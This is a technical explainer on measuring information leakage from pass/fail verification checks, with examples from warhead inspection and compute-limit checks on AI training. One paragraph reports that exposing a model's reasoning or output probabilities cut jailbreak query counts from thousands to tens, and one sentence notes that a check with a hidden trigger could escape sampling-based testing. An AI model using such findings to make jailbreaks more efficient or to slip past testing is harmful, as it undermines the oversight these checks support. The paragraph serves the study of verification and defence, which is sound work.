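Min-entropy leakage is the same however evenly the answers divide the candidates, because each answer allows one best guess, and each guess is right for one number out of 1,024. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduces Smith's example of a password checker, which leaks 1 bit by this measure even though the user nearly always learns only that one password is wrong.

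The last two rows of the table give the leakage of a single outcome. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) and later work on the same measure define it for any verdict y, including the verdicts of checks that make errors:

ℓ(y) = log₂ (maxₓ p(y|x) / p(y))

This is the largest factor, in bits, by which the verdict y can improve a guess about any property of the secret. If the check makes no errors, the numerator is 1 and the formula reduces to log₂(1/p(y)), the calculation that gave 0.19 and 3 bits for "at most 900". *On the Compositionality of Dynamic Leakage* (2019) proposes log₂(1/p(y)) as one of two measures for random checks too, but it can overstate their leakage. A verdict decided by a coin toss would count as 1 bit, whereas the pointwise formula gives 0 because the verdict reveals nothing about the secret.

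For any prior that rules nothing out, the average of the factors 2^ℓ(y), weighted by the probability of each verdict, equals the sum of the column maxima, and the base-2 logarithm of that sum is the min-capacity. For "is it 517?", a "yes" multiplies the probability of 517 by 1,024 but happens one time in 1,024, so it contributes 1 to the average. The "no" contributes the other 1. A verdict can therefore reveal many bits even when the min-capacity is low, but a verdict that reveals k bits can have a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ.

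However, that probability comes from the inspector's prior, and the host knows the secret. If the number is 517, the host is certain to lose all ten bits as soon as the inspector asks.

Whether an average is good enough depends on how much harm a rare total loss would do. Issa and colleagues explicitly assume that the system's designer accepts a random event that reveals the secret if its probability is very low. *Quantifying Dynamic Leakage* (2019) objects that a small average can hide a total leak, as it does in Smith's all-or-nothing program. The stricter guarantee in *Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) limits the leakage of each outcome separately. With a limit of 2 bits per outcome and a uniform prior, the host would allow the question about the first digit and refuse the one about 517.

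This kind of limit is more useful than a flat ban on checks that could identify the secret, because the host can choose how much any one answer may reveal. But it requires a prior again, since p(y) depends on one. The host also has to apply the limit without looking at the real value, because refusing "is it 517?" only when the number is 517 would reveal the number.

### Which outcomes to count

The one-bit ceiling holds only if the inspector can tell exactly two outcomes apart. If a check can also return "inconclusive" or no answer, there are three outcomes, and the ceiling rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Kütt and colleagues' barrier has four lamps, so its ceiling is 2 bits.

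| What the inspector can tell apart | Outcomes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Pass, fail or inconclusive | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| A separate pass or fail for each of three attributes | 8 | 3 bits |
| Pass, fail or one of 16 error codes | 18 | 4.17 bits |
| The number of failures among 100 items | 101 | 6.66 bits |
| Pass or fail, arriving in any of 60 distinguishable seconds | 120 | 6.91 bits |
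| Pass, or the one offending hash out of 1,024 | 1,025 | 10.0 bits |
| Any set of offending hashes out of 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 1,024 bits |

Combining results before release lowers the ceiling. One lamp that lights only if all three attributes pass has a ceiling of 1 bit instead of 3, and a count of failures among 100 items has a ceiling of 6.66 bits, compared with 100 for a list of individual results. The Aarhus University slides include a similar example from Smith, in which an election between two candidates publishes only the tally. With six voters there are seven possible tallies, so the result leaks 2.8 of the 6 bits in the individual votes. However, combining results prevents the inspector from learning which items failed.

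An additional outcome does not always add leakage. Suppose a check is otherwise error-free, but the equipment breaks down 5% of the time, regardless of the secret. The column maxima are then 0.95 for "pass", 0.95 for "fail" and 0.05 for "inconclusive", which add up to 1.95. The min-capacity is therefore 0.96 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit without breakdowns. The figure of 1.58 bits applies if breakdowns can depend on the secret, for instance because the software crashes on models above a certain size. The host should plan for this higher figure unless it can show that breakdowns don't depend on the secret.

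The number of possible secrets also limits how much a verdict can reveal. In a table with two rows, the column maxima add up to at most 2, so even a three-way verdict reveals at most one bit about a yes/no fact. Any other information the third answer carries is about other secrets, such as the size of the model in the example of the crashing software.

The time a check takes can reveal more than its answer. The École Polytechnique slides include an exercise on the leakage of a password checker whose running time the adversary can observe. Suppose the program that answers "is it 517?" compares the ten binary digits one at a time and stops at the first mismatch. An inspector who times the check then learns where the mismatch occurred, so there are eleven outcomes instead of two. The min-entropy leakage rises from 1 bit to 3.46 bits, and the mutual information from 0.011 bits to 2.0 bits. A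 program that always compares all ten digits before it answers would bring both figures back down.

### Randomly flipped verdicts

A host could try to get below one bit by having the equipment flip some verdicts at random. If each verdict has a 10% chance of being flipped, the largest entry in each column of the table is 0.9. These entries sum to 1.8, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits. An inspector who started at even odds on a yes/no fact would be right 90% of the time after seeing the verdict, up from 50%, which is an increase by the same factor of 1.8.

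The Shannon capacity of the same check is much lower:

1 − (0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9)) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Issa and colleagues show that Shannon capacity underestimates the leakage to an adversary who is willing to guess, because it counts only the properties of a secret that someone could reliably reconstruct from the output. A host that took 0.53 bits as a limit on guessing would expect the inspector's chance of being right to rise from 50% to at most 72%, but it actually rises to 90%.

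| Chance of a flip | Min-capacity | Shannon capacity | Most that one verdict can reveal, on any prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | no limit |
| 10% | 0.85 bits | 0.53 bits | 3.17 bits |
| 25% | 0.58 bits | 0.19 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 40% | 0.26 bits | 0.03 bits | 0.58 bits |

The last column is the logarithm of the ratio between the two entries in a column of the channel, here 0.9/0.1 = 9. Without flips, one of the entries is 0, so the ratio is infinite and a sufficiently surprising verdict can reveal any number of bits. Flipping 10% of the verdicts reduces the average ceiling only slightly, but it limits how much any single verdict can reveal. After a "yes" to "is it 517?", the inspector would consider 517 only 0.9% likely instead of certain, because nearly all "yes" verdicts would be flipped "no" verdicts. Differential privacy limits the same kind of ratio between databases that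 differ in one person's data, and it implies a similar bound. For a yes/no attribute and a ratio of 9, the formula in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues) also gives 0.85 bits.

Min-capacity also gives the right comparison for Soares and colleagues' health query, where comparing single runs gave the wrong one. The first step alone has a min-capacity of log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits. With the second step added, the largest entries are 5/6 and 1/3, and the min-capacity falls to 0.22 bits, so the second step reduces the leakage on average.

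Flips also make the check less useful to the inspector. At a 10% flip rate, one compliant item in ten fails and one violation in ten passes. Repeating the check with a new random flip each time averages out these errors, but it also reveals the answer that the flips were meant to obscure.

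## Measuring what a particular check reveals

Every pass/fail check can reveal at most one bit, but many reveal far less about the secrets a host cares about. To measure how much a check reveals, the parties need its channel, the table of probabilities for each verdict. If the inspector is present, the host has to build this table from stand-ins, because a table built from its real secrets would reveal them.

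### Filling in the table

*Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, a 2020 Sandia National Laboratories paper by Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, names non-sensitive test objects and computer simulations as sources for the numbers. The host and the inspector could do much or all of this work together.

For an AI check, it might go as follows. Suppose a check tests whether a training run stayed within a compute limit. The developer wants to hide whether its model is dense (all the weights take part in producing each word) or a mixture of experts (only some of them do). The parties train small stand-in models of both kinds, some within the limit and some over it, and run the check on 1,000 of each. These results are invented:

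| Stand-in models | Passes out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Dense, within the limit | 980 |
| Mixture of experts, within the limit | 900 |
| Dense, over the limit | 20 |
| Mixture of experts, over the limit | 100 |

An inspector who is already sure that the developer complies needs only the first two rows. The larger of the two pass rates is 0.98 and the larger of the two fail rates is 0.10, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1.08, or 0.11 bits. If the two architectures are equally likely, the mutual information is only 0.02 bits.

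These figures are estimates. With 1,000 models of each kind, sampling error alone gives the min-capacity a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.14 bits. The rates of rare verdicts are harder to estimate. If all 1,000 dense models had passed, their true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and an unexpected fail can reveal a lot. The stand-ins also have to differ from one another. If the software always gives the same verdict on the same data, testing one model 1,000 times would produce identical verdicts, which wouldn't show how other models would fare.

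### Sandia's two windows

Reinhardt and colleagues worked through an example that resembles warhead verification. A genuine object contains 7.263 microcuries (a unit of radioactivity) of caesium-137 and a second isotope, either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. The inspector wants to know whether the object in a closed container is genuine, and the host wants to hide which of the two the second isotope is. A detector counts gamma rays with energies from 579 to 735 kiloelectronvolts, and an information barrier turns the count into "valid" or "invalid". The container can be in one of six states.

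| State | Contents | Genuine? | Mean counts per second | Chance of a pass at n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Empty | no | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | Caesium, 9.3 µCi cobalt | yes | 1,510 | 0.91 |
| 2 | Caesium, 10.0 µCi yttrium | yes | 1,450 | 0.92 |
| 3 | Caesium only | no | 1,020 | 0 |
| 4 | Caesium, 14.7 µCi cobalt | no | 1,750 | 0 |
| 5 | Caesium, 12.8 µCi yttrium | no | 1,700 | 0 |

Design A passes any count within n√C of C, where C is a central value for the two genuine objects. Taking C halfway between their means gives about 1,480. Radioactive counts with a mean of C have a standard deviation of √C, here about 38, so the window extends n standard deviations on either side of C. At n = 2 it runs from about 1,403 to 1,557. Design B passes any count that falls in either of two windows, one around each genuine mean.

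The last column corrects an apparent error in the paper, where the values seem to have shifted down one row. The published table gives state 1 no chance of passing and assigns the pass probabilities 0.91 and 0.92 to states 2 and 3. But state 1 is a genuine object whose mean lies well inside the window, while the mean for state 3 lies almost 400 counts below the window.

The host cannot know the inspector's prior, so for each value of n the team searched all possible priors over the six states for the one that made the verdict most informative about the second isotope. They measured this as mutual information, which can be at most 1 bit because there are two isotopes. For the same prior, they also recorded how much the verdict revealed about whether the object was genuine.

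With design A, the leakage grew as the window widened, reaching almost 0.8 bits near n = 3.75. In a range below n = 1, very little leaked about the isotope while the inspector still learned a reasonable amount about whether the object was genuine. Design B leaked a lot about the isotope at every width. Reinhardt and colleagues conclude that design A with n below 1 might be reasonable in this example, but warn that the result depends heavily on the detector, the objects and the possible fakes. The spectra were all simulated, and the data are labelled "notional" in the accompanying slides. Reinhardt and colleagues list repeating the example in a laboratory as a next step.

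### Why the window leaks

The two genuine objects pass almost equally often. For an inspector who is sure that the container holds one of them, the min-capacity at n = 2 is log₂ 1.01, or about 0.01 bits, so a verdict based on this window reveals almost nothing about the isotope.

Suppose an inspector believes the container is equally likely to hold the genuine yttrium object or the cobalt fake. A pass then means yttrium and a fail means cobalt. The verdict answers only the agreed question, but given this inspector's prior, the answer also reveals the secret. A better detector or a better-placed window would not help, because the more reliably the check separates genuine objects from fakes, the more this inspector learns about the isotope.

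This also suggests that the published curve for design A is too low. At n = 3.75, the count rates in the table give the genuine yttrium object a pass rate of about 99.9% and the cobalt fake one of about 0.1%. At even odds between them, the verdict reveals about 0.99 bits of information on the isotope, compared with 0.8 on the published curve. At n = 1, a prior on the same two states gives about 0.37 bits. The search over priors may have stopped at a local maximum, because mutual information about a property of the state can have several peaks.

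The narrow window also makes genuine objects fail often. At n = 1, a genuine object passes only about 55% of the time, and at n = 0.5, only about 29%. An inspector would want to repeat such a check, and each repeat leaks more information.

Design B is much the same check as design A. The two genuine means are 60 counts apart, so the two windows merge into one wide window once n exceeds about 0.8. Above that value, design B at a given n behaves like design A with n about 0.8 higher. Design B leaks more information at the same n mainly because it passes more genuine objects.

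The same effect appears in the invented compute check. An inspector who expects either a compliant mixture-of-experts model or a dense model over the limit would compare the second and third rows of the table. Those two rows give a min-capacity of log₂ 1.88, or 0.91 bits, up from 0.11.

The main choice in using this kind of measurement is how seriously to take such priors. Reinhardt and colleagues consider two alternatives to the worst case, which are to assume a uniform prior or to let the host estimate the inspector's beliefs. They reject these because the parties should arrive at the result together, and both parties can agree that limiting the worst case is a reasonable goal. However, the worst case over all priors will be close to one bit for almost any accurate check whose secret could be tied to compliance, so it can't separate good designs from bad ones. Reporting two worst-case figures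 would be more useful, one over all priors and one over priors in which the secret and compliance are unrelated. At n = 2, the second figure for design A is close to zero.

### When the inspector starts out wrong

So far we have used the inspector's prior both to determine what the inspector concludes and to set the probabilities for averaging over verdicts. If the prior is wrong, the inspector can learn much more from a verdict than the average suggests.

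*Belief in Information Flow* gives a pass/fail example. A password is A, B or C. A usually reliable informant has told an attacker that it is A, so he gives A a probability of 98% and B and C 1% each. He tries A, and the system rejects it, because the password is C. He now considers B and C equally likely, so the probability he gives to the true password has risen from 1% to 50%, a factor of 50, or 5.6 bits. The mutual information between the password and the verdict, calculated from his prior, was just 0.14 bits.

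Macdonald and Kemp, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a measure for warhead inspections on the same factor. Write p for the true probabilities, which only the host knows, and q for the inspector's beliefs. If a warhead's true property is θ and the measurement gives x, the inspector learns

log₂ (q(θ|x) / q(θ))

This is positive if the result moves the inspector towards the truth and negative if it misleads. To see how much an inspector learns on average:

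1. Assume that both sides know how the measurement works, so they agree on p(x|θ). By Bayes' rule, the fraction then equals p(x|θ)/q(x), where q(x) is the probability that the inspector gave to the result in advance.
2. Average over the warheads and results that really occur, using the true probabilities: Σ p(x,θ) log₂ (p(x|θ)/q(x)).
3. Multiply and divide the fraction by p(x), the true probability of the result. The logarithm splits in two:

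average learning = Σ p(x,θ) log₂ (p(x|θ)/p(x)) + Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

The first sum is the mutual information between property and measurement, which Macdonald and Kemp call natural learning. The host can calculate it without guessing the inspector's beliefs. The second sum, corrective learning, measures how badly the inspector predicted the results, and it is zero only if those predictions were right. Corrective learning is never negative, so natural learning is a lower bound on the average.

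The error-free compute check on training methods A to D shows how large the second part can be. Suppose a developer's models actually use the methods in the proportions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so that three quarters of the models pass. Natural learning is then 0.81 bits per verdict, whatever the inspector believes.

| Pass rate the inspector expects | Natural learning | Corrective learning | Total |
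|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 (correct) | 0.81 bits | 0 | 0.81 bits |
| 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.79 bits | 1.60 bits |
| 1/1,000 | 0.81 bits | 6.66 bits | 7.47 bits |
| 0 | 0.81 bits | no limit | no limit |

### Ten thousand simulated warheads

Macdonald and Kemp compared their measure with the fall in Shannon entropy on 10,000 simulated warheads. Each warhead has one secret property, a number drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 7. Each measurement is a radiation count that scatters around that number. The inspector starts with a uniform prior between two limits, takes up to 100 measurements of each warhead, and names the most probable value after each measurement.

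The average change in both measures closely tracked the average change in the inspector's error, but the two measures differed in individual cases. Entropy fell with almost every measurement, because almost any new data makes a flat prior more peaked, whether or not it peaks in the right place. The new measure rose and fell, drifting upwards overall. Its correlation with the size of the inspector's error was 0.88, compared with 0.45 for entropy. Entropy correlated more strongly with the width of the inspector's beliefs. A host that worries about what the inspector gets right should therefore prefer the new measure, at least when reviewing individual cases.

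These correlations are for an inspector who sees the raw counts. An information barrier would reduce each count to a pass or a fail, and Macdonald and Kemp did not simulate that step. The derivation also applies to pass/fail verdicts, since x can be any observation, but the values of 0.88 and 0.45 may not hold for them.

In a second simulation, the host added a secret random offset to the measurements, and the inspector knew only the distribution of possible offsets. The inspector's estimates settled on values that were wrong by 9.5 on average. Entropy still fell, which would suggest progress, but the new measure showed a loss of accuracy in nearly every case. The lower bound from natural learning fails here because the inspector no longer understands the measurement. A host could exploit this, but only by hiding part of the procedure from the inspector, who is supposed to be able to trust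 it.

### No upper bound, and a one-bit ceiling

Macdonald and Kemp state that no general upper bound on learning exists. This is compatible with the one-bit ceiling on a pass/fail verdict because the two results average over different things.

Capacity bounds weight each possible verdict by the probability the inspector assigns to it, so a very surprising verdict gets little weight. Macdonald and Kemp instead weight each verdict by how often it actually occurs, and a verdict the inspector thought nearly impossible may occur every time. For example, when the inspector asks "is it 517?" and the number is 517, natural learning is zero, because the true value is not random to the host, and corrective learning is the full ten bits.

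If the inspector's prior is accurate, the two ways of averaging agree, and average learning can't exceed one bit. If it isn't, random errors in the check still limit learning, for example to 3.17 bits per verdict when the check flips 10% of its verdicts. *Belief in Information Flow* suggests another way to keep the figures finite, which is to consider only beliefs that give every possible secret some minimum probability.

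An inspector can also learn a lot from a verdict that does little harm. An inspector who gave the truth a probability of one in a million and learns ten bits still gives it only about one in a thousand. Macdonald and Kemp make the general point that the prior that maximises corrective learning need not be the one that leaves the inspector best informed. The host should therefore consider what the inspector is likely to know after the verdict, as well as how many bits the inspector learns.

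### Estimating leakage without opening the box

Counting passes is enough for a bare pass/fail verdict and a short list of secrets. Releases with many possible outcomes are harder to measure. For instance, if the inspector can time the verdict, many of the possible delays may never turn up in testing.

Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, use machine learning to estimate leakage. Their method treats the system as a black box and needs only pairs of secrets and outputs. It estimates the lowest error rate that any one-try guesser could achieve, which is 1 minus the vulnerability and so leads directly to min-entropy leakage. The traditional approach counts how often each output occurs with each secret, which gives no basis for a guess when an output is new. A nearest-neighbour rule instead guesses the secret that produced the most similar output seen so far. This helps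 if similar outputs tend to come from the same secret, as timings often do.

The savings can be very large, but they depend on the system. Cherubin and colleagues used synthetic systems whose true error rate was known, and counted how many examples each method needed to get within 5% of it.

| System | Counting | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, mild noise | 35,016 | 333 |
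| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, heavy noise | 152,904 | 152,698 |
| 10,000 secrets, 10,000 outputs | 95,500 | 94,204 |

They also built a system with two secrets in which neighbouring outputs always come from different secrets, and the nearest-neighbour rule did worse than counting on it. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that no method is best for every system, so their tool runs several and picks the one whose estimate settles fastest.

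Later work widened the range of measures. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2020) builds the gain function into the training data, so that an ordinary classifier learns to make the guess with the highest expected gain instead of the most probable one. *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction* (Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier, 2024) estimates mutual information from the accuracy and losses of a near-optimal predictor, because direct estimates become unreliable when outputs have many dimensions.

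These methods train a guesser and then score it, usually on fresh data. A real inspector may guess better, so on average the score is at or below the true vulnerability. The score is therefore evidence that at least this much leaks, but the host wants to know that no more than a certain amount does. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* proves limits on the gap between the score and the true vulnerability, but they assume a finite set of secrets and enough samples. One family of methods surveyed in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) uses symbolic sampling to produce provable upper and lower bounds. An agreed check would be a good candidate for these methods if both parties can examine its code.

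### Secrets too large to sample

All estimation from samples becomes harder when the secret has many possible values. Cherubin and colleagues found that, when there are at least as many secrets as outputs, both counting and nearest-neighbour estimates need at least one example of each secret. They also cite Boreale and Paolini's result that, without significant prior information about the outputs, no estimator does better than trying every possible input.

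Testing a check on a random sample can underestimate its leakage. For example, if the check is "is it 517?" and the parties test it on 100 different numbers chosen at random from 1,024, there is a 90% chance that the sample omits 517. They would then see 100 identical answers and estimate the leakage at zero, although the check's min-capacity is one bit. A check with a hidden trigger for one particular model would also appear to leak nothing if the sample missed that model.

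A 128-bit key has too many possible values to test even a tiny fraction of them. The full weights of a large model are much harder to test, because nobody has a prior to draw them from and each realistic sample would require a training run. The parties can still measure leakage about a small property of the weights, such as whether the model is a mixture of experts, but low leakage about one property doesn't show that leakage about the others is low.

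A separate limit applies to measuring richer releases. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that no method that works for all distributions can use N samples to guarantee, with high confidence, that mutual information is above about 2 ln N + 5 nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so a million samples can certify at most about 47 bits. This is because rare events can dominate the total, and an event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of never appearing in N samples. The limit does not affect a single pass/fail verdict, which carries at most one bit, but it means that testing could not establish that a detailed report leaks hundreds of bits, even if it does. For secrets and releases of this size, the host has to rely on counting the possible answers instead.

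### What exists for AI checks

No published study appears to have measured how much information a pass/fail compliance check on AI workloads leaks. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 measures other things.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves a model came from a declared fine-tuning process without revealing the training data. The paper reports "no measurable index leakage", meaning that an observer could not tell from the proofs which training examples the system had selected. This finding does not cover what someone could infer from the truth of the proven claims, and a more sensitive test might detect leakage that this one missed.

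*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) measures, in bits, how much information language models' answers leak to attackers. In experiments on seven models, the number of queries an attack needed was roughly inversely proportional to the information each answer leaked. Showing the attacker the model's reasoning or its output probabilities added about half a bit per query and cut the typical number of queries for a jailbreak (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) from thousands to tens. An evaluation environment that released a confidence score along with its verdict could create a similar problem.

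Engineers in other fields already use such estimates to set design parameters. *Neural Estimation of Information Leakage for Secure Communication System Design* (2025) changes the length of a hash one bit at a time until the estimated leakage falls just below a chosen threshold. The parties to an agreement could adjust the width of a pass window or the precision of a compute estimate in the same way.

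Warhead inspection is closer to having usable data. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* reports an experiment in which an analog barrier with no digital processors compared objects with a template of highly enriched uranium and rejected a depleted-uranium fake with high confidence. Repeating the experiment could fill in two rows of a channel, one for the genuine material and one for the fake. To measure how well the barrier hides a warhead's composition, the experimenters would also need rows for genuine objects that differ from one another, like the cobalt and yttrium objects in the Sandia example.

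For an AI check, those extra rows would be compliant training runs that differ in what the developer wants to hide. Using small models makes these runs affordable, but the check's error rates may not hold for a model thousands of times larger. Before relying on the figures, the host would have to test stand-in models of several sizes to see whether the pass rates stay the same.

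## The most that a series of chosen checks can reveal

A series of T pass/fail verdicts can reveal at most T bits, even if the inspector chooses each check after seeing all the earlier verdicts. This follows from the bound on a single verdict, because the inspector's whole plan can be treated as one large check.

### The inspector's plan as a tree

A plan for choosing checks forms a tree with the first check at the top. Each possible verdict has a branch that leads to the check the inspector would request next or, if the inspection stops there, to a leaf. Each leaf is one possible transcript. *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (Köpf and Basin, 2007) uses such trees to describe attackers who work out a cryptographic key from measurements such as running times.

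*Synthesis of Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks*, by Phan, Bang and colleagues, gives a small example in which the secret is a number from 1 to 6 and the attacker may ask whether it is at least n. The attacker first tries n = 4, then n = 5 if the answer was yes or n = 3 if it was no. The resulting decision tree has four leaves, which correspond to the candidate sets {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}.

Carrying out the plan is the same as running one check whose verdict is the transcript. The min-capacity of that check is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of leaves, here log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Each further pass/fail check can at most double the number of leaves, so T checks produce at most 2ᵀ leaves and reveal at most T bits. Like the bound on one verdict, this holds for every prior and every non-negative gain function. Choosing checks by tossing a coin doesn't help the inspector, since the coin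 only selects one of these trees.

If each check has three possible outcomes, the tree has up to 3ᵀ leaves. A series of 1,000 checks that can return "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive" could therefore reveal up to 1,000 × log₂ 3, or about 1,585 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for pass/fail checks.

Only transcripts that can actually occur count. If the inspector asks the same error-free question twice, the second answer adds no leaves.

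### What the freedom to adapt adds

The T-bit limit is the same for an inspector who fixes every check in advance. Whether an inspector can reach it depends on which questions the agreement permits.

If the checks make no errors and the inspector may ask any yes/no question, it can find the secret number from 1 to 1,024 with ten questions. It labels each candidate with a ten-digit binary number and asks for the digits one by one. Choosing later questions based on earlier answers gives it no advantage, because the same ten questions work for every number.

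Threshold questions are different because a fixed list of T thresholds cuts the range into only T + 1 intervals. Ten fixed thresholds therefore allow only 11 transcripts, or 3.46 bits. An adaptive inspector can identify one of 1,024 numbers in ten checks by halving the range each time. To be sure of identifying the number with a fixed list, the inspector would need 1,023 thresholds, one between every two neighbouring numbers.

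| Permitted questions | Most that 10 fixed checks reveal | Most that 10 adaptive checks reveal | Fixed checks to identify the number | Adaptive checks to identify the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any yes/no question | 10 bits | 10 bits | 10 | 10 |
| "Is it at most n?", for any n | 3.46 bits | 10 bits | 1,023 | 10 |
| "Is it n?", for any n | 3.46 bits | 3.46 bits | 1,023 | up to 1,023 |
| "Is it at most 900?" only | 1 bit | 1 bit | impossible | impossible |

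In the third row, each "no" removes one candidate whatever the inspector asks next, and a "yes" ends the search. In *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, Bultan (2021) describes guessing a password without repeating guesses as an adaptive strategy, but a prepared list with no repeats works just as well.

Boreale and Pampaloni's *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* gives a general limit on the advantage of adapting. If an adaptive plan makes at most l checks, and h different checks appear anywhere in its tree, then a fixed list that runs each of those h checks l times leaks at least as much. This is because no path through the tree uses any check more than l times, and the order of the verdicts does not affect the inspector's final belief. The fixed list therefore includes every verdict the adaptive inspector would have collected,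 along with some extra ones. If the checks make no errors, running each one once is enough, because repeats add nothing.

This is reassuring if only a few different checks are permitted. In one of Boreale and Pampaloni's examples, an attacker wants to find a patient's row in a ten-row hospital table and can ask about the patient's ZIP code, age and discharge date. An adaptive plan with two questions gains 2.45 bits on average, while asking all three questions in any order gains 2.92 bits. When many different checks are permitted, the theorem allows a much larger gap between adaptive plans and fixed lists of questions. The halving plan for 1,024 numbers asks ten questions on any path, but its tree contains 1,023 different thresholds, and a fixed list needs all of them to gain as much information.

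The theorem has three conditions:

- The measure of uncertainty must be continuous and concave. Concavity means that if a coin toss decides which of two distributions the secret comes from, the attacker is at least as uncertain as the average of the two cases. Shannon entropy, guessing entropy and the probability of a wrong guess all qualify. Min-entropy is not concave, but it rises and falls with the probability of a wrong guess, so the comparison between plans still holds.
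- The system must have no memory. Each answer may depend only on the secret, the current check and fresh random errors.
- The attacker must know the true prior and how the checks behave.

The T-bit bound needs none of these conditions, because it only counts leaves.

Adapting can help even more when one answer shows what to ask next. Boreale and Pampaloni describe N envelopes, one containing a secret bit and the rest containing slips that identify that envelope. An adaptive attacker needs to open at most two, while an attacker with a fixed list has to open all N to be sure of learning the bit. (The paper gives N − 1, but the unopened envelope could be the one with the bit.) An inspection result that identifies a suspicious hash could work like one of these slips if the inspector may then ask about the data behind it.

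### A ceiling set by the menu

Boreale and Pampaloni call two values of a secret indistinguishable if every permitted check gives each verdict with the same probability for both. They prove that no series of checks, adaptive or not, can reveal more than which group of indistinguishable values the secret belongs to. If there are K groups, the Shannon capacity of the menu is log₂ K bits. The hospital table has eight groups, because the patients in each of two pairs share the same ZIP code, age and discharge date, so its capacity is 3 bits. A menu with only the error-free check "at most 900" has two groups, so the check reveals at most 1 bit in total, however many times the inspector runs it.

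Köpf and Basin tested simulated circuits with keys of two to eight bits and found that this ceiling varied widely from one circuit to another. In a circuit for multiplying integers, the running time depended only on how many 1s the key contained. An eight-bit key can contain from zero to eight 1s, so any number of timings can only sort keys into nine groups and reveal at most log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Timings were more complicated in circuits for finite-field arithmetic, where one measurement revealed more than the number of 1s and a second could reveal the rest of the key.

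A host can use whichever ceiling is lower, T or log₂ K. For a long inspection with a few simple checks, log₂ K may be far lower, but it can be very hard to calculate if the inspector can choose the inputs to a program. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that even deciding whether any single check on such a menu reveals anything is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. In their construction, the program outputs a one-bit secret if the inspector's input satisfies a certain logical formula, and 0 otherwise. To know whether the menu is safe, the host would have to determine whether any input satisfies the formula. An evaluation environment that accepts new screening software from the inspector could face a similar problem.

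For small menus, a computer can find the inspector's best plan. Boreale and Pampaloni work backwards from the end of the inspection. The best plan for T checks starts with the check that maximises its own leakage plus the average leakage of the best plan for the remaining T − 1 checks. For ten checks and 1,023 thresholds, the tree of possibilities could have more than 10³⁶ nodes. That is far too many to search, but far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰⁸² for Köpf and Basin's exact method, which searches every strategy.

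Köpf and Basin therefore also use a greedy method, which at each step picks the check that immediately gains the most information. Phan and colleagues found that their greedy methods produced optimal attacks on programs that reveal a secret one segment at a time, such as a password checker that stops at the first wrong character. In general, though, an attack found this way gives only a lower limit on what an inspector could learn, so a host that needs an upper limit still has to count leaves or groups.

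### Why capacities add up and leakages may not

Suppose the host keeps a running total of leakage. For each check, it calculates the mutual information between the verdict and the secret number, always using the inspector's original, uniform prior.

If the number is 1, an inspector who halves the range each time uses thresholds of 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1. The host records 1 bit for the first check, 0.81 bits for the second and only 0.011 bits for the last, because someone who hadn't seen the earlier answers would expect to learn almost nothing from asking whether the number is at most 1. The host's total is 3.1 bits, but the inspector has identified one number out of 1,024, which is 10 bits of information. The last answer alone revealed a full bit, because only 1 and 2 were left. Averaged over all 1,024 possible numbers, the host's total would be about 7.6 bits instead of 10.

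If the inspector had fixed those ten thresholds in advance, the total of 3.1 bits would have been safe, because on average they reveal only 2 bits together. With adaptive checks, the host has to calculate each leakage from what the inspector believes at that point. Boreale and Pampaloni write this as

leakage of the plan = leakage of the first check + Σ p(y) × leakage of the rest of the plan after verdict y

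where the leakage of the rest uses the beliefs updated by y, which the host rarely knows.

Capacities avoid this problem because they are maxima over all priors, including whatever the inspector believes after the earlier verdicts. If S₁ is the sum of the column maxima for the first check, S₂ for the second and so on, the verdicts together can multiply the inspector's average chance of a correct guess by at most S₁ × S₂ × … × S_T. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the checks' min-capacities. If the inspector may choose each check from a menu, the host should use the menu's highest min-capacity for every step. Ten checks that each flip 10% of their verdicts can therefore reveal at most 8.5 bits.

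Adding capacities requires the checks' random errors to be independent. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* builds this into its definition of two checks on the same secret, where the probability of a pair of verdicts, given the secret, is the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose one check reports a secret bit but reverses it if a fair coin lands heads, and a second check reports how the coin landed. Each check alone reveals nothing about the bit, so each has a capacity of zero, but together they reveal it completely. Equipment that reuses random numbers could cause the same failure. In the coin example, counting transcripts still gives a correct limit of 2 bits.

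Retries count as new checks on the same secret. The same paper studies Crowds, a protocol for sending messages anonymously, on a network of moving devices. When a device moves out of range and breaks a route, the sender must rerun the protocol, and each repetition leaks more about the sender's identity. Similarly, an inspector who can request a retry after every technical fault gains an extra verdict each time.

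### Inspectors who pool their verdicts

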